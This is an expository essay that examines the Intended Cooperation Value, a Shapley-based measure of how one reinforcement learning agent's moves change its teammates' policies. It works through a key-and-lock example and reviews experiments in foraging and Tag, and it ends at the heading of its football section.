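# Intended cooperation as a measure of credit: when an agent's influence on others' options counts as intention

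## What does it mean to credit an agent for cooperating?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member of a group contributed to what the group achieved. It comes up when partners divide a firm's profits and when several computer programs learn to carry out a task together. Any procedure for dividing the credit among the members is a method of attribution.

Cooperation makes attribution harder, because an agent can help without producing any part of the result itself, for example by opening a door or standing where its teammates will see what to do next. Several methods try to capture this kind of help by measuring how one agent's actions change what the others can do or are likely to do. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, the Intended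 Cooperation Value (ICV), for teams of trained agents. The score depends on how an agent's actions shift its teammates' choices and can be computed without access to rewards. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret it as partly capturing what the agent intended. That is a strong interpretation, because an agent can improve a teammate's prospects by the same amount whether it does so on purpose or while pursuing something else.

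### Agents, rewards and games

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the standard textbook of the field, defines an agent as an entity that receives information about the state of its environment and chooses actions to influence that state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. After acting, the agent receives a numerical reward, and the designer of the system decides what earns it. Agents in this literature have goals only in the sense that a reward function specifies them. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts with a random policy, tries different actions, and shifts probability towards those that led to more reward over time.

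Much of the reward for a good move arrives late. A chess program may get +1 for winning and nothing before the final move, though most of the work lay in the forty moves before it. Researchers therefore use a value function, the total future reward that an agent can expect from a given situation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A winning position in chess has a high value even though no reward has arrived yet.

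When several agents share an environment, the usual model is a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward function for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that agents choose simultaneously in most such models, so no agent can adjust its choice to the others' current choices. The agents may all receive the same reward, one agent's gain may be another's loss, or the game may mix the two.

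### Why a team's reward does not show who earned it

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a foraging game in which robots move around a grid and collect apples. Each robot and each apple has a skill level, and robots next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's level. Suppose that three robots try to collect at the same time. The two on the right succeed by combining their levels, the one on the left is too weak, and all three receive +1. Someone who knows the rules can see which robots earned the reward, but a learning agent has only the states, the actions and the +1, and would have to infer from them how levels and positions affect collecting. The robot on the left is also rewarded for its failed attempt, which makes it more likely to repeat it.

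A common reward can reinforce the wrong behavior. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that share a reward. One sees an apple-like resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up somewhere else. Both receive +1, so the first agent may learn that walking away is good.

Albrecht and colleagues note that rewarding only the robots that took part would not remove the problem. The two successful robots would still have to learn that their reward depended on each other's actions and not on the third robot's. They would also have to learn which of their earlier moves mattered, since they had to walk to the apple before they could earn the reward.

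Teams of language models have the same problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) observes that when several models produce one answer and a grader scores only that answer, training updates every model as if all had contributed equally, even where one did most of the work. *COSAC* (2026), which deals with teams whose members act in a fixed order, notes that a single team reward does not provide enough information to determine each member's share, because many different divisions fit the same total.

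### The Shapley value

The best-known way of choosing among those divisions comes from the theory of cooperative games. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. His idea was to imagine the players joining one at a time, to record how much the group's result improves as each one arrives, and to average each player's improvement over all the orders in which they could have joined. With $n$ players, and with $v$ standing for the result that a given group can achieve alone, player $i$'s share is

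$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{players before } i \text{, plus } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\big].$$

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with 100 seats. Party A has 49, party B has 49 and party C has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, and a group of parties scores 1 if it can pass a vote and 0 if it can't. Suppose the parties join in the order A, B, C. A alone scores 0. B brings the total to 98 votes and raises the score to 1, so B gets credit for the whole increase. C then adds nothing. Any two parties make a majority and no single party does, so whichever party joins second always gets the 1. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats.

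For the three robots, the same calculation gives the answer a knowledgeable observer would give. If the robot on the left adds nothing to any group it joins, its improvement is 0 in every order, so its share is 0. The +1 appears when the later of the other two robots joins. Each of them is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/2.

The method is a well-established rule of fairness. Shapley proved that it is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole result; players who make the same difference to every group get the same share; a player who never makes a difference gets nothing; and when two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

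In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated Shapley values for trained agents using only the team's total reward. They ran many episodes with random subsets of the team, with and without a given agent, and averaged the difference in reward. In a chase game with three predators of speeds 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the Shapley values ranked the predators by speed, as did the number of catches. In a harvesting game with six agents, five had roughly equal values and the sixth had a value near 0, so the method can identify an agent that contributes little without a record of who picked which apples. The experimenters saw that agent wandering about without picking any apples, and when they removed it, the team's reward stayed at around 450.

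The calculation has two limits. First, someone has to decide what the world would look like without the agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried making the absent agent stand still, move at random, or copy a teammate. The ranking of agents stayed coherent, but the values changed considerably. In the harvesting game, the values from standing still and copying a teammate differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while those from copying a teammate and moving at random differed by only 20.5. The researchers attribute this to moving stand-ins disturbing the game more than still ones, for instance by stripping a tree of all its apples so that it bears no more. Second, the result is an average over many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues say it can't explain a single episode or justify a particular action, but judgements about cooperation are often about one action.

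### A key, a lock and two players

A small example from Selmonaj and colleagues is more useful for particular actions. Two players, P1 and P2, stand on a grid and must both reach a target to earn a shared reward. A lock blocks P2's best path, which is to the left, and opens if P1 steps on a key cell. Until then, P2 will probably go down, but it may go left in case P1 opens the lock. Once the lock is open, P2 has an additional move and is much surer of what to do, because most of the probability shifts to the open path. P1's step onto the key cell changes both P2's options, meaning the moves available to it, and P2's policy.

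Entropy, a quantity from information theory, is the usual measure of a policy's uncertainty. It measures, in bits, how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions: $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$. A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0, while one that picks each of four actions with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits.

Selmonaj and colleagues give the example a reward of 1 but don't specify the probabilities of success. To allow calculation, suppose, with invented numbers, that both players receive 10 if both reach the target and nothing otherwise. P1 always reaches it. P2 reaches it with probability 0.9 if the lock is open and 0.4 if it is closed. Each player's expected reward, before any deductions, is therefore 9 with the lock open and 4 with it closed. Four versions of the story differ in where the key is, when the lock opens, and what P1 does.

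In the **detour case**, the key is off P1's route, and P1 makes a detour to step on it, which reduces its payoff by 1. P1's expected payoff is then 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 4 if it had gone straight to the target.

In the **on-the-way case**, the key lies on P1's shortest route. P1 loses nothing by stepping on it and would lose 1 by avoiding it. P1 takes the shortest route, the lock opens, and P2's chances rise by the same amount as in the detour case.

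The **late case** has the same layout as the detour case, but P2 has already chosen another way when P1 opens the lock. This can easily happen when both choose at once, and P1 had no way to find out. P2's chance stays at 0.4, and P1 has given up 1 to open a path that nobody uses. Selmonaj and colleagues discuss a version of this in which P2 goes down at the same moment, and hold that P1 "would merit credit for his *intention* to open the path".

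In the **blocking case**, P1 leaves the lock closed and shuts P2's other exits. P2 then knows where to go, because only one route remains, but that route has a 0.2 chance of success. P1 hurts itself too, because they share the reward. A measure of credit still has to handle this case because trained agents do make bad moves, even if it's hard to see why a well-trained P1 would make this one.

| Case | P2's chance | Expected payoffs (P1, P2) | P1's alternative | Payoffs under the alternative (P1, P2) |
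|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.9 | 8, 9 | go straight to the target | 4, 4 |
| On the way | 0.9 | 9, 9 | walk around the key | 3, 4 |
| Late | 0.4 | 3, 4 | go straight to the target | 4, 4 |
| Blocking | 0.2 | 2, 2 | leave the exits open | 4, 4 |

The ordinary Shapley value, with the two players as its units, is not much help here because it compares P1's presence with its absence, whereas the cases differ in what P1 did once it was present. Suppose we count the common reward once, ignore P1's cost of 1, and assume that an absent player stands still. Neither player can earn anything alone, because both have to reach the target. Whoever joins second therefore brings in the whole reward, so each player always gets half: 4.5 in the detour case, 4.5 in the on-the-way case, 2 in the late case and 1 in the blocking case. P1 gets positive credit even in the blocking case, where it halved the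 team's prospects.

### Two questions about P1

Judging what P1 did requires some comparison with what it might have done, and there are two quite different comparisons to make.

One question is what others would have had if the agent had acted otherwise. This concerns the agent's influence, which is the difference its action makes to what others can do or will do, compared with another action it could have taken. Someone has to choose that other action. Albrecht and colleagues describe a family of methods, difference rewards, that compare an agent's action with doing nothing or with some default, and they warn that it is often unclear whether a sensible default exists. In the table, the alternative is going straight to the target in one row and walking around the key in another, and a different choice would change the figures. The timing of the comparison also matters, because an open lock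 may still make a difference to P2 before P2 has chosen, but not afterwards.

The other question is whether the agent would have acted otherwise if the effect had been secured anyway. Suppose the lock was going to open no matter what P1 did, and everything else stayed the same, including the key's position and the effort of reaching it. Would P1 still step on the key? For the blocking case, suppose instead that P2's exits were going to close by themselves. This is a test of intention because it checks whether the agent's preference for its action depended on the effect. With the effect secured, P2 fares the same whether or not P1 acts, so the answer depends only on what P1 stood to gain or lose from the action apart from its effect on the lock or the exits.

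The four cases show that these questions can have different answers, since an agent can help a teammate a great deal without acting for the teammate's sake, or try to help and fail. The questions also need different evidence. Replaying the game with a different move by P1 shows how much P1 influences P2's results, but it doesn't settle the intention test, because in this game the lock never opens unless P1 steps on the key.

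## How do Intended Cooperation Values measure an agent's effect on its teammates?

The Intended Cooperation Value measures an agent's influence on its teammates. To compute it, Selmonaj and colleagues replay a game played by trained agents, as if the agents had moved one after another at each time step. After each move, they look at the policies of the agents yet to move. If those policies have changed, the agent that just moved gets credit for the change. They average these credits over different move orders and over the length of the game.

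### Splitting a simultaneous move

A recording of a game with simultaneous moves contains only the situations before and after everyone moved, which isn't enough to separate the players' effects. Selmonaj and colleagues show this by adding a third player, P3, to the key-and-lock example. P3 stands below the lock and can step onto the lock cell once it is open. If P1 steps on the key while P3 also moves, and P2's policy is different afterwards, how much of the difference came from P1 and how much from P3 can't be determined from the recording.

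The replay therefore divides each time step $t$ into $n$ sub-steps, one for each agent. It starts from the recorded situation $s_{t,(0)} = s_t$. The first agent in the order moves, which gives $s_{t,(1)}$, then the second agent moves, and so on until $s_{t,(n)} = s_{t+1}$. At each sub-step, only the moving agent's part of the state may change. (The lock belongs to neither player, so the example fits this scheme only if the open lock counts as part of P1's state.) Selmonaj and colleagues call the resulting model, which has no reward function, a Sequential Value Markov Game.

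Some simulators carry out the agents' actions one by one internally, so a program can read the intermediate situations while the game is running. Other simulators carry out all the actions in parallel. For these, Selmonaj and colleagues build the intermediate situations afterwards from the recording, by giving agents that have already moved in the replay their new positions and leaving the others in their old ones.

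Such a composite may never have occurred. Suppose one robot moves into a cell that another is just leaving. If the robot moving in comes earlier in the order, the composite has both robots in the same cell. Methods that explain a model's predictions by mixing the features of different people have the same problem. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the mixture can be a husband who has never married. A trained policy will return probabilities even for an impossible situation, but there's little reason to trust them. When they apply the value function, Selmonaj and colleagues require the composite to be a situation that the game allows. This rules out two robots in one cell, but the agents may still never have encountered an allowed composite in training.

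The replay also assumes two things about the game. Each intermediate situation must depend only on the one before it and the current agent's action, and the sub-steps, averaged over the orders, must reproduce the original game's probabilities. Selmonaj and colleagues accept that the second assumption may hold only in simple environments. They still apply the method to recordings where it fails, but the sub-steps are then only a way to divide up the change and may not match how the game works.

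The moves in the replay are the ones the agents chose at the start of the time step, so no agent reacts to anything that happens between sub-steps. To express this, Selmonaj and colleagues borrow the notion of an intervention from the theory of causality, which means setting a variable to some value and disregarding whatever would normally have caused it. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use interventions to explain predictions, and one of their examples involves season, temperature and hotel occupation. A warm day is evidence that it is summer and that the hotels are full. But making the day warmer would not make it summer, so an explanation based on interventions doesn't credit the temperature with the season's effect. Agents' choices can be similarly connected. P1 may tend to go for the key when P2 is near the lock because both policies respond to the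 same positions, and this connection shouldn't be counted as an effect of P1's move. The intervention always sets P1's move to the one it actually made, never to an alternative.

### From a single change to a score

Let $\sigma$ be an order of the agents. For agent $i$, Selmonaj and colleagues define the coalition as the set of agents that come after it:

$$C^i_\sigma = \{\, j : j \text{ comes after } i \text{ in } \sigma \,\}$$

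This reverses the order used in the ordinary Shapley value, where a player joins those who arrived before it. Here the coalition consists of the agents still waiting, and agent $i$ never joins it. Let $\nu(C, s)$ stand for some quantity measured on the agents in $C$ in situation $s$, for example how certain they are about what to do. If agent $i$ moves at sub-step $k$, its contribution is the change in that quantity:

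$$\Delta\nu(C^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k)}) = \nu(C^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k)}) - \nu(C^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k-1)})$$

The coalition is the same in both terms, so the difference comes entirely from the change of situation.

An agent that moves last has an empty coalition and nobody to affect. There are $n!$ orders altogether, and agent $i$ is last in $(n-1)!$ of them. Selmonaj and colleagues leave those out and give the rest equal weight. Writing $\Sigma^i_+$ for the orders in which $i$ is not last, and $T$ for the number of time steps, the ICV is

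$$\Phi_i(\nu) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma^i_+} w\,\Delta\nu(C^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k)}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{n! - (n-1)!}.$$

Three players can be ordered in $3! = 6$ ways. P1 is last in $2! = 2$ of these orders, so the other four count, each with a weight of 1/4.

| Order of moves | Players still waiting after P1 | Weight for P1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | P2 and P3 | 1/4 |
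| P1, P3, P2 | P2 and P3 | 1/4 |
| P2, P1, P3 | P3 | 1/4 |
| P3, P1, P2 | P2 | 1/4 |
| P2, P3, P1 | nobody | left out |
| P3, P2, P1 | nobody | left out |

P2 and P3 are each still waiting to move in three of the four orders that count. If P1's move changes P2's policy by the same amount in every order, P1 receives three quarters of that amount. For a team of $n$, the fraction is $n/(2(n-1))$, which is 1 for two players and approaches one half as the team grows. The same effect on a teammate therefore receives less credit in a larger team, so scores from teams of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

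The number of orders grows very quickly. For each member of a team of ten, 3,265,920 orders count at every time step. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore draw one order at random per time step, from those in which agent $i$ is not last, and use

$$\hat\Phi_i(\nu) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta\nu(C^i_{\sigma_t}, s_{t,(k)}).$$

On average over the random draws, this estimate equals the exact score. The paper assumes that the game has many more time steps than agents, so that the randomness averages out over an episode. But this happens only if an agent's influence is spread over many steps. Suppose P1's one important act in a three-player game is stepping on the key. That act gets a single draw, and with probability 1/4 the draw puts P2 before P1, so the effect on P2 isn't counted. Averaging over many episodes removes this noise, but the estimate from one episode can be far from the exact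 score.

### Value, peakedness and consensus

The definitions leave open what $\nu$ measures. Selmonaj and colleagues propose three quantities. The simplest is the future reward that the waiting agents can expect:

$$\nu_v(C, s) = \sum_{j \in C} V^j(s)$$

If the team shares one value function, this reduces to $V(s)$. The agents studied are actor-critic models, in which each agent has a policy (the actor) and training also produces an estimate of the value function (the critic). Since training the critic requires rewards, this version of the ICV depends on them. It serves as a standard for evaluating the other versions.

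Selmonaj and colleagues show that the value version measures an advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better things turned out than the value function predicted. The usual formula adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new situation and subtracts the value of the old one. Within a time step no reward arrives and no time passes, so only the difference between the two values remains.

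They also caution that the critic has learned the value of situations in which all agents are about to act at once, whereas the replay applies it in the middle of a time step, when some agents have acted and the others have already chosen. The critic therefore estimates what the agents could expect if the game were in this situation and everyone now chose afresh. A value function that fitted the replay would also need the order and the sub-step as inputs, and it would need rewards for every sub-step. Selmonaj and colleagues decided against this because they wanted a method that requires no extra training.

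Because credit is measured against a prediction, an agent that helps more reliably receives less credit each time it helps. In the key-and-lock game, P2's expected reward was 4 with the lock closed and 9 with it open. Suppose P1 steps on the key with probability $p$, the lock otherwise stays closed, and there is no discounting. A well-trained critic then values P2's position at $4 + 5p$ before the move. If P1 opens the lock, the value rises to 9 and P1's credit is $5(1-p)$. A P1 that opens the lock one time in five receives a credit of 4 for doing so, while a P1 that opens it nine times in ten receives 0.5, although P2 gets the same open path from both.

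The second quantity is peakedness, and it needs only the policies. For agent $j$ with the action set $\mathcal{A}^j$, the entropy $H$ can't exceed $\log_2 |\mathcal{A}^j|$, the value for a policy that picks every action equally often. Peakedness is the distance below that maximum:

$$\nu_p(C, s) = \sum_{j \in C} \Big[\log_2 |\mathcal{A}^j| - H\big(\pi^j(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

A higher figure means that the waiting agents are surer of what to do. Selmonaj and colleagues depart from earlier work, which treated high entropy as a sign that an agent could reach many future situations and was better off for it. They argue that certainty is worth more in some multi-agent games. In their example, a key that opened the grey cells on the grid instead of the lock would give P2 more moves, but none that would help it reach the target.

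Peakedness is only useful for stochastic policies, which choose moves partly by chance. An agent that always picks the same move in a given situation has an entropy of 0 everywhere, so its teammates can't change that value. Selmonaj and colleagues assume stochastic policies because they consider them generally more robust in realistic environments, but the measure would hardly work without them.

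Entropy is the same whether an agent is certain about the right action or the wrong one. If P2 switches from choosing down with probability 0.9 to choosing left with probability 0.9, and the remaining probability stays evenly spread over the other actions, its entropy doesn't change. This is one reason for the third quantity, consensus. The other is to find out whether agents act as their teammates would expect.

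Consensus rests on an exchange of positions. To compare P1 with P2, one puts P1 where P2 is standing and asks what P1's policy would do there. One also puts P2 where P1 is standing and asks the same about P2. The exchange is easy to carry out because each trained agent typically receives the state with its own details in a fixed place, usually first, so a program can hand one agent's view to another agent's policy. Let $s^{(j)}$ be the situation as agent $j$ sees it. The formula is

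$$\nu_c(C, s) = \sum_{j \in C} \Big[\mathcal{J}\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^{(j)}),\, \pi^j(\cdot \mid s^{(j)})\big) + \mathcal{J}\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^{(i)}),\, \pi^j(\cdot \mid s^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the two policies in the teammate's position and the second compares them in the mover's. The function $\mathcal{J}$ measures how similar two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of them with their average $u = (p+q)/2$:

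$$\mathcal{J}(p, q) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{u(a)} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{u(a)}$$

Similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no action in common. The two sharp policies, one with a probability of 0.9 on down and the other with 0.9 on left, have the same peakedness but a similarity of only about 0.27.

As with the other quantities, the mover gets credit for the change in this one. Suppose P2 is undecided while the lock is closed, and P1 would go down with probability 0.9 in P2's place. Once P1 opens the lock, both would go left with probability 0.9. The two policies now agree completely in that position, so the first term rises to 1 and P1 gains credit. Similarity is a natural aim for agents with the same job and the same moves, but it is less obviously a sign of cooperation when one agent should hold a door while the other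 walks through it.

### The key and the lock in bits

The detour case shows how peakedness works in practice. P1 leaves its route to step on the key, and P2 has four moves. Suppose that before the lock opens P2 goes down with probability 0.5, left with probability 0.3, and up or right with probability 0.1 each. (These figures are again invented.) P2's entropy is

$$H = 0.5\log_2\frac{1}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.3} + 2 \times 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.66 \approx 1.69 \text{ bits}.$$

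Once the lock is open, P2 goes left with probability 0.9 and has a probability of 1/30 for each of the other moves:

$$H = 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 3 \times \frac{1}{30}\log_2 30 \approx 0.14 + 0.49 \approx 0.63 \text{ bits}.$$

The maximum for four moves is 2 bits, so P2's peakedness rises from about 0.31 to about 1.37 bits, an increase of about 1.06 bits. With two players, the only order that counts for P1 is the one in which it moves first, and that order has a weight of 1. P1's credit for this time step is therefore the full 1.06 bits.

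Now suppose that P3 is also on the grid and that the open lock makes P3's policy more certain by 0.14 bits. In the two orders where P1 moves first, its contribution is 1.20 bits. Its contribution is 0.14 bits if only P2 has already moved and 1.06 bits if only P3 has. These four contributions average 0.90 bits.

The final score is also divided by the number of time steps. If the two-player game lasts 50 steps and P1 has no influence on P2 in the other 49, P1's ICV for the game is about 0.02 bits. If P1 later makes P2 less certain again, the two effects partly cancel. The values for individual steps are therefore often more informative than the final score, and Selmonaj and colleagues recommend them for games too complex to follow by eye.

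In the late case, P2 has already chosen to go down when P1 steps on the key, but P1's credit is still 1.06 bits. The calculation uses P2's policy just before and just after P1's move, not P2's actual choice. The credit therefore depends on what P2 would be likely to do if it could choose again with the lock open. The value version treats the late case the same way, since the critic also assumes that everyone chooses again. P1 gets as much credit as if P2's chance of reaching the target had risen to 0.9, although it actually stays at 0.4.

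### What "intended" refers to

Selmonaj and colleagues regard this as a strength, and the word "intended" comes from it. They say that measuring only the waiting agents captures the mover's "*intention* on succeeding agents", those "whose actions have *not yet* been processed". The mover gets credit for what it has made more likely before those agents act, whether or not they go on to do it.

An intended effect, in this sense, is a change in the policies of agents whose moves the replay has not yet processed. The agents actually chose at the same moment, and the replay's random order determines which of them are still waiting. P1's effect on P2 therefore counts as intended only when the order puts P2 after P1, even though nothing about P1 differs between orders.

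P1's beliefs don't enter the calculation, so it gets 1.06 bits for stepping on the key whether or not it has learned what the key does. The score does depend on what P2 can see, because P2 won't change its policy if it doesn't notice the open lock. Selmonaj and colleagues assume that every agent sees the whole state and warn that the scores become less accurate when this isn't true.

$\nu_p$ also leaves out P1's goals. The detour case and the on-the-way case both score 1.06 bits if P2's policy shifts in the same way, because P1's own payoff isn't part of the calculation. The value version leaves it out too, since it adds up only the expected rewards of the agents in the coalition, which never includes P1. With a shared value function, P1's rewards count, but only as part of the team's.

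The score compares the situation after P1's move with the situation before it, and doesn't consider other moves P1 could have made. When discussing consensus, Selmonaj and colleagues do consider other moves. They call an action a best response, in terms of alignment with the teammates' strategies, if no other available action would raise consensus more. Computing an ICV doesn't require this comparison, so P1 would receive as much credit for stepping on the key if it had no other choice as it would if it could have walked past.

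A possible defence is that training rewards moves that lead to success, so a well-trained agent that keeps opening locks for its teammate may well do so because of what the open lock leads to. Selmonaj and colleagues assume that training has finished, which gives this defence some support. But they note that the method works at any point during training, and early in training an agent moves more or less at random. If it steps on the key by chance and its teammate's policy responds, it still gets the credit.

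### Which of Shapley's conditions survive?

Selmonaj and colleagues describe ICVs as an adaptation of the Shapley value. They list the Shapley value's four fairness conditions but do not prove that ICVs meet them, though the formulas are simple enough to check.

Additivity still holds. An ICV is a weighted sum of changes in $\nu$, so if $\nu$ is the sum of two quantities, the score is the sum of their two scores. The condition that a player who makes no difference gets nothing also holds, but in a changed sense. An agent whose moves never affect its teammates' policies has a peakedness score of 0, because every term in the sum is 0. Such an agent may still have done most of the work. For example, a robot that collects apples by itself can earn the team a large reward.

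Symmetry holds if all orders are equally likely and exchanging two agents in every order also exchanges their contributions, because the two agents then get the same average score. Selmonaj and colleagues also allow a fixed order, in which an agent's position affects its score. For the ordinary Shapley value, Frye and colleagues report that unequal weights on the orders give up symmetry but preserve the other three conditions. A fixed order is worse for ICVs, because the last agent has nobody left to affect and can't earn any credit.

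Efficiency, the condition that the shares add up to the whole, does not survive. In the ordinary Shapley value, as Heskes and colleagues point out, it holds in every single order because the sum telescopes: the result after one player joins is the starting point for the next player, so all the intermediate results cancel. With ICVs they don't, because the group that the calculation measures gets smaller at each sub-step. Write $f_j(s)$ for agent $j$'s peakedness in situation $s$, and let the agents move in the order 1, 2, 3, starting from $s_0$. Their contributions are

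$$\begin{aligned}
\text{agent 1:}&\quad [f_2(s_1) + f_3(s_1)] - [f_2(s_0) + f_3(s_0)] \\
\text{agent 2:}&\quad f_3(s_2) - f_3(s_1) \\
\text{agent 3:}&\quad \text{none}
\end{aligned}$$

The two terms $f_3(s_1)$ cancel, but $f_2(s_1)$ remains, because agent 2 has left the coalition by the time it moves. The total is $[f_2(s_1) - f_2(s_0)] + [f_3(s_2) - f_3(s_0)]$, which is how much the peakedness of agent 2's and agent 3's policies had changed by the time each moved. The change in the whole team's peakedness from $s_0$ to $s_3$ also includes any change for agent 1, and any change for each of the other two from its own turn onward.

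A shared value function keeps the measured quantity the same at each sub-step, but efficiency still fails because the last mover's contribution isn't counted. Suppose two players each press a switch, and the team's value is 1 if both switches are pressed and 0 otherwise. The first press doesn't change the value, and the second raises it to 1 but isn't counted because it comes last. Both players therefore have an ICV of 0, whereas their ordinary Shapley values would be 1/2 each. ICVs are average effects, so they can't be read as shares of what the team achieved.

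The loss of efficiency doesn't come simply from letting the order matter. *Consistency to the Values for Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, by Feng, Driessen and Still, discusses games in which a group's worth depends on the order in which its members joined. Sánchez and Bergantiños defined a Shapley value for such games in 1997. Its shares add up to the worth of the whole group averaged over all possible orders, and it is again the only value that meets all four conditions, once they take account of the places at which a player can join. But in those games, a player who has joined stays in the group whose worth is being measured.

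ICVs could have the same property if the calculation measured all the agents at every sub-step and kept the orders in which an agent moves last. The intermediate terms would then cancel, and the scores would add up to the change in the whole team. But each agent would also get credit for becoming more certain itself and changing the policies of agents that had already moved. The calculation would no longer be restricted to agents still waiting to move, and that restriction is the only part of the method that the word "intended" refers to.

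## What did the experiments with these values show?

Selmonaj and colleagues tested the ICV on trained agents in a foraging task, a chase game and simulated football. They asked whether peakedness and consensus, which can be computed from the agents' policies alone, could substitute for the value version of the score, which needs a critic trained on rewards. If moves that make teammates more certain also tend to raise their expected reward, an observer without access to rewards can use certainty instead. The games had no independent record of what the agents were trying to do, so the experiments could not test whether the scores measure intention.

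| Game | Players' interests | Critic | Scores averaged over | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | shared | one per agent | 500 episodes | about 0.06 |
| Tag | shared within a side, opposed between sides | one per agent | 500 episodes | 0.08 |
| Google Research Football | shared within a team, opposed between teams | one for the team | 50 matches of 3,000 steps | 0.04 |

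Selmonaj and colleagues normalized the measured quantities and then divided all the scores by a scaling constant, the largest average score in each game, so the largest score in every plot is close to 1. Equal scores in two plots therefore don't mean equal effects, and a score of 1 in football represents half as large an effect as a score of 1 in Tag. The unscaled averages are small, partly because an agent's positive and negative effects can cancel out over a game.

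### Foraging

The foraging task is a stricter version of the apple game described by Albrecht and colleagues. Three agents earn a reward only if they stand on separate cells around the same apple and perform a "load" action at the same moment.

In the situation Selmonaj and colleagues examine most closely, agent 1 moves right and ends up just below an apple. All three agents become more certain of what to do, and their expected rewards rise. Their explanation is that agent 1's new position makes it clear to the others where to go. Over the rest of the game, each agent's expected reward also tends to rise as its entropy falls, and the averages over 500 episodes show the same pattern. Certainty and value correspond more closely in this game than in the other two.

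Value and certainty would both rise during a successful game even if no agent paid attention to the others, which could explain at least part of the agreement. Expected value rises as the agents approach the apple because the reward is closer in time and so is discounted less. Certainty rises because there is less left to decide; an agent that has reached its cell only has to load.

Selmonaj and colleagues also measure what they call an agent's choices. They hold the other agents' actions fixed and count the moves that would turn out at least as well as the agent's value function predicts. This number fell as value rose, which they take as further support. But the count depends on certainty. Suppose an agent has four moves with expected rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 4. If it picks them equally often, it can expect 7, and two of the moves do at least that well. If it picks the best move with probability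 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, it can expect 9.6, and only one move does at least that well. The number of choices halves, although the agent still has the same four moves with the same expected rewards.

The results for consensus are more mixed. Agents A0 and A1 gained credit on the part of the measure that puts the teammates in the mover's position, but A2 did not, despite having the same role. Selmonaj and colleagues take the gains as a sign that A0 and A1 acted as the others would have expected. The part that puts the mover in its teammates' positions showed small negative effects, mainly on A0 and A2. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that the preferences of the agents who weren't moving were "not fully satisfied". That seems a lot to infer from a difference between policies, since two agents can want the same apple and have learned different ways to reach it.

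The example of agent 1 is also weak evidence of intention. Agent 1 can't earn a reward unless it stands next to the apple, so it would have had good reason to make the same move even if its teammates had already known exactly where to go. This resembles the on-the-way case, in which P1 opens the lock for P2 by taking its own shortest route.

### Tag

In Tag, predators try to catch prey. Selmonaj and colleagues first followed one prey through a single episode and found a "reasonable alignment" between its expected reward and its certainty. The prey's policy also stayed very different from the predators' policies, as expected, since prey should not run towards predators.

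They then averaged over 500 episodes, measuring each player's effect on its own side as consensus and its effect on the other side as dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the similarity used for consensus. They report the scores of one predator and one prey because the players on each side are interchangeable.

The results for the prey were largely as expected. Its effects on value matched its effects on certainty and on agreement with the other prey, although it also made play more similar to that of the predators. For the predators, the relation between certainty and benefit was reversed. Selmonaj and colleagues report that predators benefit from being less predictable and keeping their choices open when they engage the prey. This is plausible in a chase, because a predator that has committed to one direction is easier to dodge.

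The predators' effect on the prey is stronger evidence against the idea that certainty can replace value. When predators approached, the prey's expected reward was low, but it became more certain of what to do, probably because it had to flee. An observer who saw only the peakedness scores would credit the predators with helping the prey.

This happens because a trained policy tends to strongly favour one move when it is much better than the others, whereas the value function reflects how good the agent's prospects are overall. A prey with a predator beside it may have only one move that gives it some chance of escape, while a prey in an empty corner of the field may have four equally safe moves. The first prey's policy is therefore more certain, even though its prospects are worse.

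The blocking case from the key-and-lock game works the same way. Suppose P2 starts with the undecided policy used earlier, which has an entropy of 1.69 bits, and P1 closes off P2's exits until P2 takes the one remaining route with probability 0.9. P2's entropy falls to 0.63 bits, and P1 gets a credit of 1.06 bits, the same as for opening the lock, even though P2's chance of reaching the target drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

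Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that peakedness "may signal both positive and negative contributions" and suggest using knowledge of the task to interpret the scores. In the foraging game, for instance, an agent that strongly favors loading is probably doing well. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the method works without rewards, because someone who knows which decisions are good in a game already has much of the information that a reward function would supply.

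### Football

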